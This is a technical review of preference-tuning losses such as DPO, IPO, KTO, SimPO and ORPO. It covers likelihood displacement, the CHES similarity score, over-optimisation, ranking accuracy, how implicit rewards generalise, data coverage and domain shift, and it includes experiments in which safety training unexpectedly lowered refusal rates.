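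*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains why training produces the likelihood displacement that a loss permits. It traces the cause to the way a language model scores tokens. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden vector. A higher score means a higher probability.

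When both answers in a pair are single tokens, a training step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels. Every other token's score then rises or falls according to how well its vector lines up with that difference.

An invented example in two dimensions shows how this can favour the opposite answer. The first coordinate stands for denial and the second for emphasis. "No" has the vector (2, 0), "Never" has (2, 2) and "Yes" has (−2, −1). If annotators prefer "No" to "Never", the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (0, −2). The denial coordinates cancel, so the update only moves the hidden vector away from emphasis. Moving it by half this difference changes the scores by 0 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". A model that started at 60% "No", 10% "Never" and 30% "Yes"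 ends at 42%, 1% and 57%. The preference loss has fallen because the gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

A real training step also changes the tokens' own vectors, which directly raises the chosen token's probability. Displacement occurs only if the movement of the hidden vector outweighs this effect. Razin and colleagues prove that with a single prompt, one-token answers and a frozen hidden vector, the chosen token never loses probability. The proof counts against an earlier explanation, based on such frozen models, that lowering the rejected answer's probability shifts probability towards tokens that are already likely.

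One test of this account used prompts that ask a model whether it would say a given statement. Each run began with an imitation stage, followed by 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, and the runs used different prompts. In OLMo-1B, trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. In Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39. These are the largest falls between any two training steps, averaged over runs, so the probabilities at the end of training may have been higher.

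In OLMo, the opposite answer gained probability only briefly. "Yes" had gained 0.40 after 5 steps, but by step 25 nearly all the probability had gone to " no" and " No", which have a leading space but mean the same as the chosen answer. IPO followed the same pattern more slowly. "Yes" had gained 0.50 by step 25, and the spaced forms of "no" were dominant by step 100. The IPO runs used a tenth of DPO's learning rate, which could explain the delay. Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to a much worse answer, so whether the label applies here depends on when training stops.

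### Measuring similarity in longer answers

For answers of any length, the condition for displacement has a simple form. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. If a loss weights them equally, a small step of plain gradient descent on that pair lowers the chosen answer's probability whenever

g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖² > 0.

The first term measures how much a change that affects one answer also affects the other. The second measures how strongly the step directly raises the probability of the chosen answer.

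Computing these gradients for every pair is expensive, so Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper score with the same shape. They add up the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of each answer, giving H⁺ and H⁻, and define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) as

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training. The score simplifies their theory, which multiplies each inner product by a coefficient that can be negative. They set all the coefficients to one because more than 69% were positive on average in the models and datasets they checked.

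In a test of the score, models were trained with DPO on separate sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. The higher a set's CHES scores, the more the chosen answers' log-probabilities fell, and in the lowest-scoring sets they rose. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of the final hidden vectors predicted the falls. IPO gave similar results on AlpacaFarm, so the same property of the data drives displacement under both losses.

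Pairs with high CHES scores often have a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. Hidden vectors in current models nearly always have positive inner products with each other, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. CHES therefore depends on length as well as meaning, and Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version to filter data.

### Training to refuse, with fewer refusals

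The most serious case involves safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to train them to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every harmful prompt in SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusals. A judge model ranked refusals above compliant answers, and a reward model broke ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals.

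DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Choosing randomly between answers of the same type gave similar results, so the way the reward model scored refusals did not cause the drop.

The model had written both the chosen and rejected answers, and most of the chosen ones were proper refusals. Unsafe chosen answers therefore cannot explain the result, as they could in the Olmo experiment with HH-Harmless. Auditing the stances in the data would not have revealed a problem.

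The size of the fall probably depends on the training settings. Razin and colleagues used the largest learning rate that kept training stable, 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the highest rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried on SFT-initialised models. Razin and colleagues also stress that displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction training, where many answers are acceptable.

### Which losses are exposed

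Razin and colleagues ran these experiments with DPO and IPO. Their theory also covers the hinge loss and the other losses in Tang and colleagues' family, and they extend it to SimPO and to losses with a supervised term. They leave open whether it applies to KTO and ORPO.

The first-step weights give a rough way to compare the losses. If a loss pushes the chosen answer's probability up with weight w⁺ and the rejected answer's down with weight w⁻, the chosen answer's probability still falls when the overlap (g⁺ · g⁻)/‖g⁺‖² exceeds w⁺/w⁻. The thresholds below assume plain gradient descent on one pair.

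| Loss | Overlap above which the chosen answer falls |
|---|---|
| DPO, IPO, SLiC hinge | 1 |
| KTO with λ_D = λ_U | 1 |
| SimPO | rejected answer's length divided by chosen answer's length |
| ORPO | almost 12 in the expenses example |

KTO starts with the same exposure as DPO, even though it is pointwise. SimPO is less exposed when the rejected answer is longer, which is when CHES scores tend to be high, but more exposed when the chosen answer is longer. ORPO is the least exposed because of its imitation term. These thresholds apply only to the first step, before the weights change, and Razin and colleagues did not test them experimentally for KTO, SimPO or ORPO.

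In a later paper, *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Ma, Shi and colleagues propose a different cause. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities and find that the derivative for the rejected answer is larger by a factor of π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x). They argue that DPO therefore mainly lowers the probability of rejected answers and leaves unseen answers with too much probability. They report that their reweighted loss, Balanced-DPO, works better.

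The argument has three weaknesses. First, training changes the probabilities only through the network's parameters, and a parameter's effect on a probability is proportional to that probability. The factor therefore cancels, leaving DPO's known equal weights on the two log-probabilities. Second, the imbalance reverses when the rejected answer is the likelier one, as in the expenses example. Third, Ma and colleagues assume that the gradients of different answers' scores are almost at right angles, whereas Razin and colleagues attribute displacement to overlap between answers.

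Their simulation is more informative. It has 100 possible answers, and the annotators' favourite differs from the model's. When the pairs came uniformly from all the answers, DPO's updates spread to answers far from both favourites. When the pairs came from the model's own distribution, DPO behaved much like the reinforcement learning method PPO. This suggests that the source of the answers matters at least as much as the loss. But a model's own answers aren't necessarily safe to train on, since the refusal experiment also used them.

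### Getting worse with more training

Over-optimisation occurs when training continues to improve the measure it targets while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied it in RLHF, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that it would over-optimise too.

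Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, at seven values of β. With each loss, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those in the dataset more often at first, then less often, as the policy moved further from the reference. Tang and colleagues had found the same pattern with six losses. When β let the policy move far from the reference, most models performed best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, so seeing the same pairs repeatedly cannot be the cause of the decline.

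DPO and the hinge loss performed alike. IPO stayed closer to the reference and declined less, and its 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues connect this to IPO's fixed target. But they compared the losses at the same β, where IPO trains toward a much smaller margin than DPO on most pairs, so some of its apparent resistance to decline may come from moving less from the reference.

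They also fitted a curve from Gao and colleagues' work on RLHF. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, quality follows

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The curve halved the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. That one formula fits both RLHF and the offline losses weakens any inference from the shared decline. RLHF samples new answers throughout training and scores them with a separate model, so similar declines can come from procedures that differ in much more than the loss.

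Displacement can occur while a model is improving. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality at first improved as the chosen answers became less likely, and fell only later. This is to be expected when the reference policy has been fine-tuned on the chosen answers, as it often is, because those answers then resemble samples from it. The average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over samples from the reference is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Almost any movement away from the reference will therefore lower the average log-probability of the chosen answers, even if it improves the model. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models without this fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation.

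### Wrong rankings that survive training

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that most preference-tuned models score below 60% on common datasets. On AlpacaFarm, two public DPO models scored 42%, while Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT scored 40%. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat with RLHF, so this failure is not limited to offline losses.

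Chosen answers are often longer, which lowers their total probability, so a score of 40% does not mean that the models prefer bad answers. When probabilities are averaged over tokens, all four models score 53% or 54%, which is still close to chance.

DPO can leave pairs ranked incorrectly because it starts from a reference policy that ranks them incorrectly. If the reference policy favours the rejected answer by c units of log-probability, the ranking becomes correct only when the DPO loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, the loss must fall from its initial value of 0.693 to 0.437 when c is 6, but to 0.002 when c is 60. Training can therefore reduce the average loss substantially by widening the margins of pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

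Ranking the rejected answer above the chosen one is a separate failure from displacement. A chosen answer can lose most of its probability and still rank above the rejected one, as it usually did in Razin and colleagues' experiments. It can also rank below the rejected answer even after gaining probability.

Correcting more rankings does not necessarily produce a better model. In one experiment, researchers multiplied the reference term in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2 and trained Pythia 2.8B with each version. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's parameters stayed near their starting values. As the parameters moved further away, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. A loss that removes the reference policy may therefore correct more rankings but produce worse text.

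### Longer answers and SimPO's averaging

Annotators often prefer the longer of two answers, and DPO can exaggerate this tendency. Its implicit reward adds up the changes in log-probability over an answer's tokens. If each token's log-probability rises by 0.02, a 50-token answer gains 1 unit and a 400-token answer gains 8. When the chosen answer is longer, a slight rise across its tokens produces a large margin without teaching the model much about quality. Earlier work that Rafailov and colleagues cite found that DPO models wrote longer and longer answers during training, even after their win rates had stopped improving.

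Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a model's answers predicted their implicit rewards. Length predicted reward best in the smallest model and in models trained with a high β, which kept them close to the reference model. The researchers suggest that models rely more on simple features when they have little capacity or can't move far from the reference. If so, raising β to prevent over-optimisation could make models rely more on length.

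Adding a length penalty to DPO did not stop the decline in quality, so length is only one of the features that training can exploit. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalized version raised length-corrected win rates but did worse than ordinary DPO when the policy stayed near the reference model.

SimPO averages an answer's log-probability over its tokens, so length alone no longer increases the margin. A rise of 0.02 per token counts as 0.02 whether the answer has 50 tokens or 400. But annotators may still prefer long answers, and SimPO can learn that preference through features such as extra examples or additional sections. Averaging also creates a mismatch with generation, because a model samples from its token probabilities, not from their average over an answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* notes that nobody knows how to sample from the averaged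 score.

### What the remedies change

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies for the drop in refusals: adding a supervised term on the chosen answers, replacing the data with clearer human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The table gives the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability.

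| Training | Gemma, DPO | Llama, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | −73.4 | −65.9 |
| Supervised term added | +20.2 | +28.6 | +10.1 | +20.3 |
| Clearer pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | +27.4 | +26.2 |
| Least similar 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | −45.9 | −29.2 |

With DPO, all three remedies prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering increased refusals more than the supervised term did, even though only the supervised term removed displacement. With filtering, the chosen answers still lost a great deal of probability, but it must have moved to other refusals, which made the displacement harmless.

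The comparison does not isolate the effect of similarity, because the filtered runs also involved far less training. Five per cent of roughly 370 training prompts is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose. The benefit also disappeared when the researchers kept more than 15 per cent of the pairs.

Filtering limits what the model can learn. The pairs with the lowest scores tend to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so the model learns from them whether to refuse but little about how to refuse well. In a dataset about contested opinions, the same filter would probably favour pairs with opposed stances, and so widen the value gap. A supervised term has a different drawback, because it also reinforces any stance the two answers share.

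Pointwise losses can limit displacement by giving each answer its own target. Cal-DPO, for example, pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up harder the further it falls. But Cal-DPO scored best on the 8-billion-parameter model at β = 0.0003, which puts the targets at about ±1,667. With targets that large, a fall of 50 in the chosen answer's log-probability strengthens the push by only 3%. The setting with the best benchmark score therefore removed most of the protection, and pointwise losses still scored lower than pairwise ones.

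KTO raises a desirable answer's probability less strongly once that probability has fallen far, because the slope of its loss is greatest near the baseline and flattens on both sides. If the answer's log-ratio has dropped to −59, roughly the average fall for Gemma under DPO, KTO at β = 0.1 pushes it up with about 1% of the initial strength, or less if the baseline has risen. So even though KTO scores answers separately, it may not recover one that has already lost most of its probability.

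### The same fault with different answers

A shared fault is little evidence that two models have the same values, as a small change to the first example shows. In this version, two unjudged answers take the place of C. One supports a policy and the other opposes it, and each has a probability of 0.2 under the reference. After training, two models both give A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.02, but one gives the supporting answer 0.70 and the opposing answer 0.08, while the other does the reverse. The models have the same displacement, the same margin between A and B, and the same KL divergence from the reference, so every loss in the first table, including the pointwise ones, is the same for both models.

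Which of these models training produces depends on the similarities the network has learned between texts. Models that start from the same parameters have the same similarities at first, which is a reason to expect the lost probability to go to the same place. The one-token experiments support this for DPO and IPO, at least in a very simple setting. Both losses moved OLMo first towards "Yes" and then towards other spellings of "no".

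There is weak evidence, however, that SimPO shifts a model's values differently from DPO. On immigration and climate change, both losses made Bhatia and colleagues' Llama model less neutral but moved it towards opposite stances. Counting only neutral answers would not have revealed this difference.

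## Whether the learned ranking holds on new prompts

A policy trained with DPO can rank any two answers to any prompt, because its implicit reward scores every answer. If the model learned a value rather than memorizing the annotators' choices, this ranking should agree with annotators on prompts and answers outside the training data. On unfamiliar chat data, DPO's implicit reward agrees with annotators less often than a separate reward model trained on the same pairs does. Results on mathematics and code conflict, and nearly all the evidence concerns DPO.

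### DPO against a separate reward model

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with the kind of explicit reward model used in RLHF. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, all now old models, with both methods on the same preference pairs. They then measured how often each method scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. Guessing would give 50%.

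In three of the study's five settings, the training data were UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Models were tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets, which differed in prompts, answers and annotators all at once. The other two settings used only Gemma-2B and changed one thing at a time. One kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used new answers written by Llama 3 models, and the other moved from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles.

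Across the five settings, DPO's accuracy on shifted data was on average 3 percentage points lower than the explicit reward model's, and at most 7 points lower. The two were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit model did better in 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets it did better in more than 90%.

Both methods lose accuracy under distribution shift, and most of the loss is common to both. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set in Lin and colleagues' results, DPO's accuracy fell about 13 points, from 76.7% on familiar data to 63.5% on unfamiliar data, while the explicit model's fell about 10, from 76.6% to 66.3%. Some of this loss may not be error, since annotators in different datasets may want different things. DPO did better than the explicit model in a few cases. After training on Arena, for example, the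 Gemma-2B version of DPO scored about a point higher on UltraFeedback and Nectar, another chat dataset.

A small difference in ranking can matter when developers use the ranking to label new data. Lin and colleagues had Gemma-2B write new answers, labelled them with either the explicit or the implicit reward, and continued training with DPO. After two rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

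A newer benchmark gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO was correct on 55.4% of pairs. Four explicit reward models of similar size scored between 62% and 70%. Their developers trained them on different data, so the gap may have little to do with DPO.

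### How a paraphrase changes the reward

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigate why two such similar methods generalise differently, and they trace the gap to the exact tokens in an answer.

Their argument follows a single training step, on the simplifying assumption that the network's hidden vectors stay fixed. Let q(y) be the hidden vector that the network produces after reading a prompt and a whole answer y. The explicit reward is the inner product of q(y) with a vector of trained weights. A step on one preference pair changes the reward of some other answer y′ in proportion to

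q(y′) · [q(y⁺) − q(y⁻)].

The wording of y′ matters only through its hidden vector. Hidden vectors reflect meaning fairly well, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer should gain reward along with the original.

The implicit reward depends on the probability of each token, so its change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from y′ and one from a training answer. Each term multiplies the inner product of the hidden vectors at the two positions by a coefficient. For a token a in y′ and a token b in the chosen answer, the coefficient is

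1[a = b] − π(a | context of b) − π(b | context of a) + the inner product of the two next-token distributions.

The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is always positive for identical tokens. For different tokens, it is likely to be negative when each could plausibly replace the other, as synonyms often can. Training a model to say "yes" can therefore lower the reward for "certainly".

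Suppose a model has four possible one-word answers. Annotators prefer "yes" to "no", and training raises the network's internal score for "yes" by 1 and lowers its score for "no" by 1. The other two words appear in no preference pair, so their scores stay the same.

| Answer | Reference probability | Probability after training | Implicit reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | 0.73 | +0.06 |
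| certainly | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| nope | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| no | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.14 |

"Certainly" means the same as "yes" here, but its reward has fallen while the reward for "yes" has risen. It now has the same reward as "nope", which means the opposite. An explicit reward could avoid this. Suppose the hidden vectors are (1, 0) for "yes", (−1, 0) for "no", (0.9, 0.2) for "certainly" and (−0.8, 0.2) for "nope". A step along (2, 0), the difference between the vectors for "yes" and "no", raises the reward for "certainly" by 1.8 and lowers the reward for "nope" by 1.6.

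Razin and colleagues prove that the tie in this example is general. With fixed hidden vectors and one-token answers, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking two tokens absent from the training answers stays at 50% however long training lasts. The explicit reward can rank them correctly if the hidden vectors separate them in the right way.

### Tests with new wording and new subjects

To test this in full networks, the researchers used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing answers, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". Four small models learned to prefer agreement. On new prompts with the original answers, the explicit and implicit rewards both always ranked the answers correctly. With paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward still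 always ranked them correctly, but the implicit reward did so only about 2% of the time, on both old and new prompts.

The learned ranking therefore held on new prompts as long as the answers used familiar words. This fits a proof by Im and Li, which Razin and colleagues cite, that an implicit reward can generalise well to unseen prompts when the answers are the same as in training.

The implicit reward's 2% accuracy, far below the 50% that the simplified theory predicts, probably depends on the particular phrases. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the rejected training answers but none of the chosen ones. Training would have lowered the probability of "My" as an opening word, which would count against the agreeing paraphrases. This is still reliance on surface wording, but other paraphrases might have produced a less extreme result.

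Razin and colleagues then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. They used either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, which contains correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. For the chat models, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
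|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In mathematics, the implicit reward was almost perfectly accurate on solutions from its own dataset but close to chance on solutions from another. The explicit reward's accuracy did not drop on the other dataset.

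The chat results support the explanation less clearly. Rewording the answers lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit reward's by 4.4. In both cases, the drop was roughly a third of the lead over chance. The implicit reward was less accurate on the reworded answers, but it was already less accurate on the originals. Razin and colleagues reply that even the original held-out answers differ in wording from the training answers, resembling them in content but not in their exact tokens. That is plausible, but it means the paraphrases and translations add little evidence.

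Lin and colleagues found no such gap on held-out pairs, perhaps because their UltraFeedback runs used about 100,000 training pairs, which would have included many more ways of saying the same thing than the 2,000 pairs Razin and colleagues used. Razin and colleagues trained for five epochs, until both kinds of reward ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly.

The implicit reward's advantage on mathematics and code is also uncertain. The reasoning section of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, tests mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B models trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% on it with the explicit reward and 71.7% with the implicit one, the reverse of Razin and colleagues' result. In both studies, which reward scored higher changed with the training data.

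### Other explanations for the gap

Razin and colleagues prove that a model's implicit reward can rank answers correctly even if the model rarely writes a correct one. Some researchers had suggested that implicit rewards are harder to learn because the model must be able to write good answers as well as recognise them. The proof shows that an implicit reward can place every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin h while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most e^h. With a margin of 5, that factor is about 148, so if the reference policy solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, a model that ranks all the solutions correctly may still solve it only about once in seven billion.

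They confirmed this with a puzzle whose answer is a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. After a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,000 of these puzzles, its implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases, slightly better than the explicit reward's 98.0%. The same model never produced a correct route when asked for one.

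Razin and colleagues also tested two other differences between the rewards on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The implicit reward uses the hidden vectors at every token, whereas the explicit reward normally uses only the last token's, so they built an explicit reward from the average over all tokens. They also built an implicit reward without a reference policy. Neither change closed the gap. These results don't prove that token cues are the only cause, and the researchers expect other factors to contribute.

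### What the data must cover

Ranking answers correctly is not enough to make a model write good ones, because a policy may give most of its probability to answers unlike any in the data. Global coverage is the condition that offline losses such as DPO need to be sure of reaching the optimal policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse the case in which the reference policy wrote the answers in the dataset. The condition then requires a constant C such that, for every possible policy π and every answer y,

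π(y|x) ≤ C · π_ref(y|x).

For every possible answer, some policy always gives that answer. The condition therefore requires the reference policy to give every possible answer a probability of at least 1/C, so C must be at least the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²²⁵ answers of 50 tokens. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO allows an error proportional to C, so it guarantees nothing when C is this large.

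RLHF needs only local coverage, which is the same condition limited to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. This is enough because RLHF's KL penalty applies to answers sampled from the policy, whereas DPO's applies only to answers in the dataset.

The proof that DPO can fail relies on a small error in the implicit reward. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers and never gives a third, and the trained policy's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both of the first two. The comparison between them is unaffected, so the DPO loss doesn't change. But at β = 0.1, each has only e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its ideal probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer. At β = 0.003, the best setting for DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, the same error would give the third answer 96%. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the trained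 policy's divergence from the reference would be finite, unlike in the proof, but it could still be very large.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, had made a similar argument with a three-answer example like those earlier in this report. They proved that the policies that minimise the DPO loss include every policy RLHF can produce from a reward model that fits the data, plus some that RLHF cannot produce. Song and colleagues object that the example assumes unanimous annotators and allows arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. Their own proof needs neither assumption, so the problem does not depend on such extreme cases.

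Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a task with eight prompts and eight possible answers, using data that compared only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one omitted answer from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also scored omitted answers too highly, but the KL penalty kept the policy from favouring them.

Their experiments with language models are consistent with this account but don't isolate the effect of coverage. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca gave safe answers 55.4% of the time after DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. Fine-tuning the model on SafeRLHF's safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8%. The extra stage brought the model closer to the preference data, but it also trained the model directly to give safe answers. In a test on competitive programming, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of problems after SFT, but after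 DPO it wrote meaningless code and solved none. Probability moving to text the preference data didn't cover could have caused this, but so could poorly chosen training settings.

Song and colleagues test this more directly by adding the missing penalty. Their method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the preference pairs but also samples unlabelled answers from the policy and penalises their divergence from the reference. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Because it samples from the policy, HyPO is no longer purely offline, and the comparison is meant to show what that sampling adds.

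A network can give good answers despite poor coverage, because it can generalise through the features that answers share. Song and colleagues describe three equally likely answers with the feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the first is the best, but the data compare only the other two, and annotators prefer (½, ½). Training then favours the first feature over the second. If it changes the three scores by +1, 0 and −1, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Both compared answers become less likely, while the best answer, which no annotator saw, becomes twice as likely. The same mechanism produced "Yes" from a preference for "No" over "Never", so it can help or harm depending on which features the network has learned.

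### Which variants these results cover

Lin et al. and Razin et al. trained their implicit rewards only with the DPO loss. Song et al. prove that DPO and IPO can fail without global coverage, and conjecture that the same is true of other offline losses that contrast answers.

| Loss | Score that ranks the answers | Ranking tested on shifted data in the two studies | Proof of failure without global coverage |
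|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log-ratio to the reference policy | yes | yes |
| IPO | log-ratio to the reference policy | no | yes |
| SLiC hinge | log-ratio to the reference policy | no | no |
| KTO | log-ratio to the reference policy | no | no |
| SimPO | average log-probability per token | no | no |
| ORPO | log-odds of the length-averaged likelihood | no | no |

IPO and the reference-based hinge loss probably share DPO's sensitivity to wording. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, the shape of the loss affects only the size of each update, while the token coefficients come from how the reward uses the model's probabilities. With one-token answers and fixed hidden vectors, neither loss could separate "certainly" from "nope". The imitation term in the original SLiC-HF would break the exact tie.

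KTO could also break the tie, because once training is under way it may push the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with different strengths. Unseen tokens would then gain or lose score based on how probable they already were, not on what they mean, so KTO has no obvious advantage on paraphrases.

Ranking answers more accurately would not necessarily make these models write better ones. Rafailov and colleagues compared the accuracy of the implicit reward with the win rate of the generated summaries for DPO, IPO and the hinge loss. They found almost no relationship for DPO or the hinge loss. They found a weak one for IPO, but it disappeared among models of the same size, because it came from larger models being better at both ranking and writing summaries.

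SimPO and ORPO use different formulas but would rank the same model's answers identically, because an answer's log-odds rise whenever its average log-probability rises. In the closest existing test, Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward without a reference policy was as sensitive to wording as the ordinary version. That reward used the total log-probability, so the result doesn't show what averaging over tokens would do.

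Without a reference policy, the score also reflects how likely each response was under the model before preference training. In the four-word example, SimPO's score would correctly rank "certainly" above "nope", but only because "certainly" was already twice as likely under the starting model. A fair test of SimPO or ORPO on paraphrases would have to compare the trained model's ranking with the starting model's before attributing any of it to the preference data.

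## How models trained with different losses behave in a new domain

How well a model ranks other people's answers is only indirect evidence of what it will write. Two studies tested what models write more directly, by training separate models with DPO, KTO and ORPO on one kind of prompt and examining their responses to another kind. The ranking of the three losses depends on the base model, the SFT data and the task, and training data from the new domain often matters more than the loss. The losses differ most clearly in safety, and much of that difference looks like one of degree.

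### From Reddit posts to news articles

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B trained with SFT, the three offline losses, PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. Each experiment had a source domain with preference labels and a target domain without them. The shifts were from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from safety comparisons about cybercrime to requests involving violence.

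For summaries and advice, the score is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5-nano preferred the model's text to a human-written reference. The table gives the summarisation results when both SFT and preference training used Reddit data. The gap is the source score minus the target score.

| Training | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Gap | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
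| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 | 41.8% | 39.1% | 2.6 |
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 | 43.1% | 39.0% | 4.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 | 40.7% | 41.7% | −1.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 | 40.9% | 39.6% | 1.2 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 | 67.3% | 54.0% | 13.3 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 | 48.2% | 41.7% | 6.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 51.1% | 42.8% | 8.3 |

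DPO and GRPO score almost the same on news, the target domain. Their gaps on Llama differ, at 31.8 points for DPO and 3.8 for GRPO, because DPO does far better on Reddit posts, the source domain. Most of DPO's gap was already there after SFT. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the two gaps that offline losses specialise too much in the source domain, but the target scores don't support so sharp a contrast. PPO's negative gap reflects a fall in its Reddit score from 59.6% to 44.3%, which they attribute partly to unstable training.

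On Llama, DPO raised the win rate by 30.3 points on Reddit posts and 22.0 on news, while KTO raised it by 21.5 and 15.0. About 70% of each improvement carried over to news, as one would expect if the model learned much the same things from KTO as from DPO, but less thoroughly. This isn't proof, because a win rate doesn't show which features of a summary led the judge to prefer it.

### Whether the order of the losses survives

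The next table gives target scores for the offline losses with the SFT data held fixed. The preference data always came from the source domain.

| Target task | SFT data | Llama: DPO | Llama: KTO | Llama: ORPO | OLMo: DPO | OLMo: KTO | OLMo: ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | none | 38.3% | 41.0% | 47.6% | 40.1% | 40.0% | 40.7% |
| News summaries | source | 58.1% | 51.1% | 35.3% | 41.7% | 39.6% | 54.0% |
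| News summaries | both domains | 68.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% | 66.9% | 62.1% | 56.6% |
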